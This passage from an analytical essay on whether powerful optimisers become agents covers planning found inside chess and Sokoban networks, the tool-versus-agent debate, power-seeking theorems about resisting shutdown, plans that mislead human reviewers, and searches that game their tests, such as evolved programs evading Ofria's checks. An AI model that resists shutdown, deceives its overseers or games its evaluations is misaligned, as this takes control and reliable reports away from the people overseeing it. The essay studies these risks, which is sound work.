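When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead was working normally, but the later layers usually replaced the correct move with a quieter one. In 97% of cases, the network's own estimate of who would win was more favourable after the correct move than after the one it chose. Sacrifices featured in 87% of the solutions, and the researchers suspected that a general preference for safe chess was overriding the look-ahead. When they adjusted the network's activity to weaken that preference,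 the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

So Hubinger and colleagues were largely right about chess, and the reply's prediction that a network of this kind would contain no search was probably wrong. But heuristics can still override a winning plan. Leela is also a favourable case for look-ahead, because its developers trained the network on the results of an earlier version's searches. It doesn't show whether planning would appear without a planner to imitate.

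### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a better test of that. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. They cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure, but they included a memory and three rounds of calculation before each move, which could allow planning to develop.

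The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predicted plan became more accurate.

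To test whether these plans caused the moves, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. Without changing the puzzle, the researchers altered the network's activity to strengthen the probe's signal for "never" on the squares of the short route and the signal for the first step of the long route.

| What the researchers redirected | Took the long route after the edit | After a random edit of similar size |
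|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for edits to the last layer, but edits to the two earlier layers also worked much better than random ones. In the examples the researchers inspected, the network's whole plan switched to the long route, so the edits seem to have changed the plan and not just the next step.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same type and could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo, and that its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. The network loses 0.1 points per step but earns 10 for solving a puzzle, so taking extra steps to gain time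 to calculate can be worthwhile.

The Sokoban network's circling resembles, on a tiny scale, the instrumental goal in Bostrom's example of software that acquires more computers, because it gives the network extra computing time that helps it solve the puzzle. However, the network circles using the ordinary moves of the game, and training could have produced this as a habit, without the network calculating how much the extra time would help.

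### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In a follow-up, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning procedure itself. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square. Of these, 59 represent paths. For example, a high number in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The procedure has four main parts:

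1. The network marks likely first steps next to the boxes and likely last steps next to the targets.
2. Fixed patterns of connections extend each path by a square or so at a time. They prefer to continue straight and turn only when the way is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

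Erasing the information that the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels. In another test, removing the connections between two competing directions left both paths active instead of just one.

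They also showed that the procedure can work on larger puzzles than those used in training. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, but it solved a 40 by 40 puzzle after they made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

The paper concludes that mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. This is convincing if the term means a network that has learned to plan, but less clearly so under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicit objective. The strengths of competing paths work somewhat like scores, but they don't depend on a path's length, even though the training rewards penalised every step. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the network take the longer path.

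The 2024 study also suggested, with low confidence, that the network does not compare rival plans. The 2025 finding that paths compete is evidence against this, although the network may compare only parts of plans, not whole solutions.

### Are these networks lookup tables?

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from March 2026, proposes that capable systems can consist of a vast number of short calculations that feed into one another. Its author would have expected systems as capable as today's language models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and thinks this structure may explain why they don't seem to. Each calculation can have only as many steps as the network has layers, which leaves little room for a deep search. The author admits the argument is weaker for models that reason at length in writing, because they can chain many calculations together.

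The post is about language models, but the game networks are relevant to it. Leela's network has only 15 layers and still looks several moves ahead, so a limited number of steps does not rule out planning. The Sokoban network applies the same path-building connections all over the board, so it is very unlike a table of stored answers. The post's description fits Leela's overridden checkmates better, because several calculations seem to pull towards different moves there, and the one that looks furthest ahead does not always determine the choice.

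### Wrong targets and blind spots

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned the wrong target in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program usually avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end. This mistake was much less common when training included some levels with the coin in other places.

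This is the red-door example in a real system. But the experiment did not show that the program searched for ways to reach the end of the level. Heuristics for moving right and jumping over obstacles might produce the same behaviour. So a program can competently pursue an unintended target without being a mesa-optimiser. The Sokoban network does plan, but its learned preferences differ from its reward only in harmless ways.

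Go programs show a different kind of failure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was poor at ordinary Go. In its best-known strategy, the attacker lets KataGo surround some of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then captures the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. A 2024 follow-up tested three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

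KataGo uses an explicit search as well as a trained network, so even a system that plans can fail badly in situations its training rarely covered. This significantly limits any claim that a strong narrow system will reach its goal whatever the obstacles. The route finder does not have this weakness, because its proof covers every possible tour.

### Whether these systems have goals beyond the game

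None of these experiments found a goal outside the game, but most of them were not designed to look for one. A probe trained to find pushes or chess moves would not reveal a preference for staying switched on. Even in the Sokoban network, the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

The way these systems were trained is the better reason to doubt that such goals exist. The Sokoban network receives a picture of the warehouse and can only move in four directions. Nothing in the picture shows whether somebody is about to switch off the computer, and no move can prevent it. Representing this possibility would not have helped a network solve more puzzles, so training would not have favoured it. Leela's network likewise receives only a chess position.

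This reasoning depends on what a system observes and what its actions affect during training, so it would not apply in the same way to a broader system. If a warehouse robot learned from experience that it delivered fewer boxes when people switched it off, and some of its actions could stop them from doing so, training might favour those actions even though the robot's only job was to move boxes.

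## The argument that a strong search for plans behaves like an agent

Training might teach a warehouse robot to stop people from switching it off. Some researchers think a powerful search for plans could lead to the same behaviour without that training, because the plans that best achieve almost any objective include steps that keep people from interfering. If they are right, a program is not much safer just because it only looks for plans and never acts on them. The main opposing argument is Holden Karnofsky's case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012).

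### Tools, and the difficulty of explaining a plan

As Karnofsky defines them, a tool and an agent calculate the best action in the same way, but the tool then summarises the calculation instead of acting on it. Programmers can therefore choose to build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the two steps. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its best candidates with a score for each.

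*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* explains that neither of a tool's instructions is to make the quantity high. The program may misinterpret a question and rank a bad answer first, but it has no reason to trick anyone into accepting it. This distinguishes tools from the "oracles" that MIRI had discussed, which were agents that people would either confine or give the goal of answering questions helpfully.

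Karnofsky expected general AI to work as a tool by default, since nearly all existing software can. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. In that case, programmers could always make the system stop after the scoring. He did not think self-improvement had to produce an agent either, since a tool could help rewrite its own code for a fixed number of rounds and the result would be another tool.

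Yudkowsky replied that a tool sounds safe only because the description is in ordinary English. To build one that plans in the real world, somebody would have to specify what the user wants, how to model the world, how to find good plans without checking every possibility, and how to explain the result. A Google Maps route is easy to explain, because anyone can look at it and see what it involves. But a full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a tree of billions of continuations. If a program recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to check that the protein would fold as predicted.

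If we insisted on plans that people understand, the program would need a way to choose between explanations, and this choice could go wrong. Yudkowsky adapted a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program favours reports that will prove accurate. It reports that death is certain. The patient loses hope and dies, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the report was accurate.

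Predictions can cause the same problem. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader worried that a program searching for the prediction most likely to come true would choose self-fulfilling ones. For instance, a public forecast that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that make it fail.

In these examples, the program takes the effects of its own output into account. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that the predicted outcome of an action could mean two things: what would happen if people carried out the action, or what would happen if the computer recommended it. The plan finder uses the first meaning. The similar program that ranks texts by the profit from printing them uses the second. Suppose each program has found a cautious plan and a risky one, and a plan earns nothing if the company's staff reject it:

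| Printed text | Profit if the staff follow it | Chance that they follow it | Expected profit from printing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan, clearly explained | £10 million | 100% | £10 million |
| Risky plan, clearly explained | £30 million | 20% | £6 million |
| Risky plan, vaguely explained | £30 million | 90% | £27 million |

The plan finder prints the risky plan, but if it prints every plan in a fixed format that makes the risks clear, the staff will probably reject this one. The program that ranks texts would choose the vague version, which would mislead the staff even though nobody had told the program to deceive anyone.

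Karnofsky is therefore right that a tool, as he defines it, has no reason to deceive its users. But a program is a tool in this sense only if neither its ranking nor its summary depends on how users will react. Yudkowsky is right that this becomes harder to ensure as plans become harder to explain.

One reader proposed testing MIRI's position by trying to prove that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. A respondent defended only the weaker claim that a tool gone wrong would look much like an agent gone wrong, because both depend on getting the same difficult mathematics right. The respondent conceded that tools might still be somewhat safer.

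### The argument in four premises

Even a clearly explained plan may be dangerous to follow. Several writers have argued that this makes a strong search for plans as dangerous as an agent, and their arguments share four premises:

1. The system searches over plans that affect the world.
2. It scores them with a broad model of their consequences.
3. High-scoring plans tend to gain resources and remove obstacles, including human interference.
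4. Someone, or some other program, carries out the plan.

If all four premises are true, the world moves towards the system's objective despite people's resistance, much as it would if the system were an agent. Bostrom's example of software that acquires more computers to answer a question mainly illustrates the third premise.

Stuart Armstrong gives a simpler version in *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan makes full use of the user's resources, and one of those is the AI. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. Without stating this aim, the plan might get people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong considers an indirect way of making it an agent.

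A reader objected that a tool instructed to do a finite task and stop will not create an agent that carries on, just as Google Maps doesn't send us to Timbuktu when we ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Others answered that a plan's effects can continue after the program that printed it has stopped. One of them imagined a two-module machine that has to solve a problem as cheaply as possible. The problem requires only one module, so the machine sells the other on eBay, even though its owner will need it tomorrow.

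The pseudonymous writer Veedrac tells a longer story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* about a language model that has no wants or memory and can't think coherently for more than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model prints a short program that gets a list of ideas from a language model, has the model write code for each idea, and runs the code.

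The model prints this because it is a good answer, not because it wants to become an agent. In the story, the user sensibly doesn't run the program. If they did, it might crash or place a dozen orders. In the worst case, later calls to the model would add a timer, shared records and ways to recover from errors, until the programs together worked as a capable agent. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the answers are, and that an agent is merely an effective means of acting on them.

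In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo described a similar case, a planner that only writes down its plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked why this should be safer than a machine that acts, if both select plans by the same standard. A laboratory that receives the DNA sequence for something dangerous will make the same thing whether a computer sends the sequence or a person retypes it.

Ngo then suggested a planner that works only on imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that anyone could make it dangerous, without changing how it works, by giving it a description of the real situation. Ngo still thought developers might train a planner to put nearly all its effort into the problem and very little into manipulating people, perhaps by restricting it to short outlines. Yudkowsky answered that if an outline was valuable and hard to find,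 the planner must have worked through many complicated facts about the world to find it, and that this was the source of the danger.

### Trying the premises on three systems

| Premise | Route finder | Chess engine | Plan finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches over plans that affect the world | Only orders of stops | Only legal chess moves | Yes, purchases and messages |
| Has a broad model of consequences | No, only travel times | No, only chess | Yes |
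| High-scoring plans gain resources and remove obstacles | No | Yes, but only on the board | Probably |
| Someone carries out the plan | Usually | Usually | If its readers agree |

The route finder fully meets only the last premise. Every candidate is an order of the same stops, so none includes a second van or a bribe to reopen a closed road, however strong the search is. Armstrong's plan of turning the program into an agent isn't an order of stops, so the route finder cannot output it.

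Systems much less general than people had expected have met several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from this evidence against the idea that hard problems generally require broader systems. Veedrac accepts that optimising a simple quantity within a sufficiently restricted domain is safe. The argument therefore doesn't apply to every powerful optimiser.

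The argument was made for the plan finder. Suppose a takeover of a supplier would be very profitable, but managers may lose their nerve halfway through. Plans that include a contract with a heavy cancellation penalty would then score higher, because the penalty discourages the managers from backing out. The plan finder can also consider messages to an inspector who might block the deal. It finds these steps by comparing profits, and has no dislike of interference.

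The plan finder might also recommend creating an agent. Leaving the plan finder out of its own model would not prevent this, since it could recommend buying other software. In Veedrac's story, when the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling a different model. But recommending an agent is not always sinister. A consultant who advises a company to hire a sales director on commission is also recommending an agent with a goal. The risk depends on whether people can supervise and dismiss the agent.

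### Why high-scoring plans might seek power

The third premise is a version of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses Bostrom's standard statement of it: some things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a convergent instrumental goal, roughly, as one that an agent with randomly generated preferences is likely to pursue if it always chooses the option with the highest expected value. The randomness represents our ignorance of what an agent will want.

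In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall that leads to rooms A and B, one of which it must then choose and stay in. The three possible endings are worth 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which is worth what. In four of the six ways to assign these values, the most valuable ending is one of the rooms, so a patient robot will stay on. If there were nine rooms, switching off would be best in only one case in ten.

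Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward possible from that state onwards. The discount rate γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the rewards the states might have. In the example, being switched off has a power of 2, the average of the three values. The hall has a power of about 2.67, because the robot can choose the better of two rooms.

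"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one state offers all the same possible futures as another under different labels, and perhaps more, then it has at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. Under some further conditions, moving to the state with more options is also at least as likely to be optimal as moving to the other. These results are about which course of action is best, so they apply equally to a program that only prints that course of action.

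Thorstad has three objections to using this theorem to predict a catastrophe:

- Resisting shutdown is not the same as trying to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it.
- The result depends on how we count states. If switching off led to ten harmless dreams instead of one blank state, the best ending would be a dream in 10 out of 12 cases, and most such robots would switch off. Either the danger is easy to remove, or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.
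- An agent acts on the values it has. That most rearrangements of those values would favour staying on tells us little about this agent, unless we know how its developers might have given it different values.

The second and third objections show that the theorem can't give us the probability that a real system will resist shutdown, because nobody draws a system's objective at random from all possible assignments of rewards.

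The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful for most of the goals an agent might have from the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue power, as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Random desires produce only a bias towards some choices, as in the robot's four cases out of six.

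Clark answers that an incentive to persist can follow from assumptions about an agent's situation, without any assumption about how likely different goals are. But Clark concedes that even if we know the direction of an incentive, we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing the incentive's size.

Thorstad also points out that agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of them, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. This is a good objection to predictions about agents in general, but it is weaker against the plan finder, which ranks plans only by profit. If its model predicted that a robbery would be profitable, even allowing for the chance of arrest, nothing else in the ranking would count against it. Only the people who read the plan, or limits that somebody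 had written into the search, could then rule the robbery out.

Language models may also differ, because they have learned from a lot of human writing. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI gives everybody tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. GPT-4o rejected the plan on moral grounds. This is some evidence about the plans that language models will propose, but very little about a program that searches for the highest predicted score.

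### A chess engine's resources

Chess shows instrumental convergence on a small scale. Strong engines usually play to win material and increase their mobility, roughly the number of moves their pieces can make. Both help with checkmate in most positions, and capturing an opponent's pieces also removes obstacles. An engine doesn't need a separate goal of winning rooks, because a search for winning positions will favour moves that win them.

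These are only tendencies. An engine will sacrifice its queen if this forces checkmate. If it is losing, it may even leave itself with no options by giving away its last mobile piece, because a player who has no legal move and is not in check gets a draw by stalemate.

The engine also protects its king, since checkmate loses the game. But it does nothing to protect the computer it runs on, because its search only looks for useful resources among the things chess moves can affect. Those don't include electricity or the operator's willingness to keep the engine running. An engine could become much stronger at chess without this changing. The general argument that resources are useful therefore holds even for a narrow system, but the resources may have no importance outside the game.

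The plan finder's actual objective, profit, deserves more attention than an average over random objectives. Money helps to make more money, and an employee who cancels a profitable plan reduces profit, so many of the best plans will probably involve gaining resources and limiting interference. They won't necessarily do so to a catastrophic degree, since a company that breaks the law may lose customers, and a good model would include that loss in the predicted profit.

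### Whether a dangerous plan makes its finder an agent

Suppose the plan finder prints a plan that would make the company rich by poisoning a river. The plan is dangerous, but the plan finder still fails the causal test and Carlsmith's test of agentic planning, so it isn't an agent on the stricter definitions. But if somebody connects it to a script that executes each step and runs the plan finder again whenever a step fails, the two programs together behave like an agent. The script could be very crude, since, as Veedrac observes, the part that acts doesn't have to be the clever part.

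So the four premises can all be true of a system that is not an agent. They support the conclusion that a planner's danger does not depend on whether it is an agent, but not the claim that every strong search for plans is one. The route finder has a great deal of optimisation power, measured in bits, and hardly any agency. This counts against a critic in the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, who says that agency is clearly not independent of optimisation power on any reasonable definitions. The critic may still be right that the two usually go together in systems that affect the world in many ways.

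*Agents are dangerous* argues that agents are more likely to be dangerous than optimisation alone, because an agent's general-purpose search is limited only by its world model in what it can optimise. The plan finder's search is nearly as broad, so breadth doesn't distinguish it well from an agent. Persistence is a clearer difference. If managers reject its plan, the plan finder does not argue with them, hide a copy of the plan or try again through another department. Veedrac acknowledges that declining to run the paperclip program would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it.

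The fourth premise therefore matters for safety, but it protects people only if they understand the plans they read. In another comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a reader warned that people who follow big, complicated plans without understanding them could unknowingly help a program take over the world. The reader thought the program would probably need more intelligence to succeed this way than by acting directly. People may also stop checking plans because an agent that acts at once is faster.

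### Searches that exploit their evaluators

A search can produce results its users don't want even when it has no broad model and no plan to gain power. It looks for high scores, and if the evaluator has a fault, some of the highest scores may come from that fault.

Thorstad gives two examples of programs that learned from rewards. In one, a program lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. In the other, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of one part of the red brick. It learned to turn the brick over rather than stack it. These programs might count as agents on some definitions, but simpler searches have done similar things.

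In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. A program varied the connections between transistors on a real circuit board and kept the variants whose output was closest to the desired signal. Some of the best circuits worked as radio receivers instead of oscillators, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. Neither the circuits nor the program that selected them had any information about radio. The evaluator measured only the output, so circuits that picked up a signal could score as well as circuits that generated one.

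Digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves with random changes, has produced many such cases. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population from becoming faster at copying itself. The software tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. But the population kept getting faster, because programs evolved that did not copy themselves when given the test inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs spread that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck.

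These programs had no model of a person or a test, though an observer might say they were hiding from Ofria. Mutants that happened to pass the test left more copies. This is a small example of the third premise without the second, since the population overcame human interference without having a broad model of consequences. As with antibiotic resistance, this took a very large number of attempts.

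Program searches still find such faults. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that looked for faster versions of programs that run on graphics chips. A language model wrote the candidates, and an automatic test checked and timed them. The company later acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in the test that let some candidates avoid the correctness check. Because a language model was involved, this case is weaker evidence about goalless search than the radio circuit, but no candidate had to be an agent to score highly.

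The evaluator determines what a search can exploit. The route finder adds up walking times from a fixed table. If a typing error puts two distant bars zero minutes apart, the best tour will probably use that link and take longer to walk than calculated, although the proof that it is the shortest will still be correct for the table. When the evaluator is a physical test, as with the radio circuit, anything that affects the measurement can affect the score, including equipment the experimenters didn't know was relevant.

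The plan finder's evaluator makes predictions, which will contain errors even if nobody has made an obvious mistake. Suppose that 1,000 plans would each earn £10 million, but the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £5 million. On average, the plan that looks best will have a predicted profit of about £26 million. If the program searches a million such plans, the best prediction will average about £34 million, but the plan will still earn £10 million. A stronger search makes the best prediction more misleading because it selects from more errors. Checking the winning plan with a second model whose errors are independent of the first model's would reveal most of this exaggeration. This is one of several safeguards that leave the search unchanged.

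## The argument that agents will outperform tools

Gwern gives two reasons for expecting agents to displace tools. The first is that checking a plan before anyone acts on it takes time, so a company that skips the check may overtake one that doesn't. The second is that a system that can choose its own data and experiments will also get better at finding answers. Together they are the main case for the practical claim that people will end up with agents even if powerful optimisers without goals are possible.

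### The cost of waiting for a person

The first argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time, so speeding up that part further helps less. Gwern's example is a trading program that needs a person's approval. If approval takes half the time, the process can at most double in speed, however fast the program becomes.

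Suppose that the program takes one minute to choose a trade and the person takes another minute to approve it. Here is what happens if only the program gets faster:

| Program's time | Total time with approval | Speed-up from removing approval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 2 times |
| 6 seconds | 66 seconds | 11 times |
| 0.6 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 101 times |

If a person still does part of the work, making the program 100 times faster only halves the total time, but it makes removing the person far more attractive. A firm might then accept a replacement that is worse in other ways.

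People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players use engines during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players chose from moves suggested by several engines. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

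Customers often don't want advice. Someone who asks for a route wants to arrive, and would usually be happy not to drive. YouTube's recommender used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. The company then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes into account how a recommendation affects what the viewer does later. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. This is Gwern's most telling example, because the system became more like an agent while still only recommending videos.

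However, Amdahl's law is a strong argument against human approval only if approval takes a large share of the total time. The computation for the Korean bars took decades of processor time, so an hour checking the tour before setting out would make almost no difference. The pressure to remove people is greatest when a system makes many quick decisions and somebody has to approve each one. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

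### Choosing what to learn from

The second argument starts from the fact that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a glue fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within one degree. It can test the glue at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough. If the laboratory instead chose all its test temperatures at random in advance, it would need about 2,000. Gwern cites a similar general result, in which the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

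Choices can also help in many other ways. A network can choose which parts of a picture to examine closely and how long to work on a hard question. A training program can choose the next examples or adjust its own settings. Choice is especially valuable when success requires a long series of correct actions. A large collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection would have no success to imitate. A system that can move the arm can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it.

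AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds that Go networks trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies too poor for any human to have played. Self-play doesn't remove every such gap, though, as KataGo's losses to a weak attacking program show.

These examples show that choosing data and computations can make a system much better at its job, but not that the system must be an agent in the sense that worries people. The laboratory's rule for choosing temperatures fits in one sentence, and a device like a thermostat could follow it. Branch and bound also chooses what to compute next, and AlphaGo's self-play affects only a simulated board. None of these choices gives a system a reason to resist being switched off.

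Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system that can model and control more of them can do more. This is true, but a developer can still limit a system's control to the inner layers. A program that chooses its training examples badly wastes electricity, whereas one that can buy data or persuade people to provide it may harm someone.

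A little choice can also provide most of the benefit. In one of Gwern's own examples, the longest expected delay is much shorter when customers look at two random queues and join the shorter one than when they join a queue at random. Looking at three or more queues adds much less. This is a special case, but it shows that performance need not rise in proportion to a system's freedom.

Gwern also questions Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, suggesting that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". Google presumably keeps testing different versions on its users to see which they use most. The users' journeys change the traffic, and the program then receives the new traffic data. This describes the company and its software together well, but not the search for a shortest route, which would work the same way if Google stopped all its tests.

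### The proof that an agent can match a tool

Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. Let *T* be the set of policies available to a system that can only give answers, and *A* the set available to one that can also act. An agent can always give an answer and do nothing else, so every policy in *T* is also in *A*. The best policy in a larger set can't be worse than the best in a smaller one. If *V*(π) measures how well a policy π does the job, then

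max *V*(π) over *A* ≥ max *V*(π) over *T*

An agent can outperform a tool when actions are useful, and does as well as the tool when they are not. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a horizon long enough for exploring to produce a net benefit.

Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 70% of cases. A second program can also order an extra test, but has to find out whether the test helps, so it orders the test in 500 of its first 1,000 cases. If the test is misleading and lowers its accuracy to 60%, the second program makes about 50 more mistakes than the first in those 500 cases. If there are only 1,000 cases, the first program, a tool, does better. Over a million cases, 50 mistakes hardly matter, and if the test had instead raised accuracy to 80%, the second program would have gained nearly 100,000 correct answers.

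The example also depends on the agent surviving its experiments. If one exploratory action can destroy the factory or kill the patient, the agent may have no later cases in which to make up for the loss.

A more general weakness is that the inequality compares the best policies in each set, while developers get whichever policy their training finds, and a larger set takes more searching. Gwern concedes that training a system to make more of its own choices can take much more computation, but expects better results in the end. The proof can't support that expectation, because it doesn't cover training. The proof also doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools. An agent could decline to act whenever acting would be harmful, but somebody has to make sure that it does.

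By the same reasoning, a general language model could match a specialised chess engine, because chess moves can be written as text and a large enough network could in principle produce the right ones. In practice, general language models play chess far worse than specialised engines, so the reasoning does not predict how real systems will perform.

### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes the most developed alternative, Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, general intelligence is a property of a large collection of systems. Each system performs bounded tasks, such as translating a document or designing a part, so none needs every ability.

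Bostrom argued that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, because there are too many and some would change before the work was finished. A general system that learns new tasks by itself would therefore have a great advantage. Drexler answers that developing software is itself a task, so a collection of services can include some that develop new services. The system that develops a service remains separate from it, and neither has to modify itself.

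A single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler points out that medical research consists of many jobs, including modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Separate systems could do these jobs, and others could look for faults in their work. People would continue to approve experiments on patients, as the law already requires.

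Drexler also answers the argument about speed. Missile defence and financial trading may require decisions that are too fast for people, so competition will favour direct control by AI. Strategic decisions allow more time, however, so a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options to choose from. People can develop a strategy slowly even when it calls for very fast responses. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy provides for immediate retaliation.

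Competition might also make services narrower. If developers optimise a component for a bounded task, any computing time it spends on something else is wasted. Drexler writes that such components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is plausible for a route finder, but less so for the plan finder, whose objective is open-ended, because working out how to remove an obstructive inspector is part of its task.

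The services model allows for agents. Drexler counts self-driving cars as agents and expects many useful products of this kind. But the model removes the need for a single self-modifying agent with broad goals in the world. Drexler still thinks people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it, partly because so many want to, and good services would make the work easier. A group of connected services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it, and somebody might deliberately build a system to make as much money as possible.

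Language models have weakened one part of this picture, because developers did not have to assemble general ability from a complete set of specialised services. One model can translate, write programs and draft plans. But a company can still give a broad model a bounded job. Drexler had already argued that a translation system might need very wide knowledge of the world without having any task beyond translating the text.

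### What people choose to build

Gwern and Drexler both expect people to build agents, though they disagree about whether there are good reasons to. Neither expectation implies that advanced AI has to be goal-directed. People want machines that help them achieve their goals, which is a reason to build goal-directed systems but doesn't prove that nothing else would work. If goal-directedness were unavoidable, the only remedy would be to avoid building powerful systems, but if it is a choice, developers can look for other designs that do the same work, and laws or persuasion can change what they build.

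It may also be enough for a person and a machine to pursue a goal together. For example, a manager could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan only as far as that evening. The company would pursue a long-term goal, but the machine would have no goal that lasted beyond the day. This would not guarantee safety, because a very powerful machine could do a great deal of damage in a day. The manager would also be tempted to hand over more decisions as the machine became more capable than the manager.

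### Ten thousand agents and a mathematical proof

The strongest recent example of agents' success comes from mathematics, which Ngo used as an example of a field where a program might excel without real-world goals. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a general model, working as a large team of agents, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest and driven by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important AI proof to date by a significant margin.

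The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to one another. They exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another general model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

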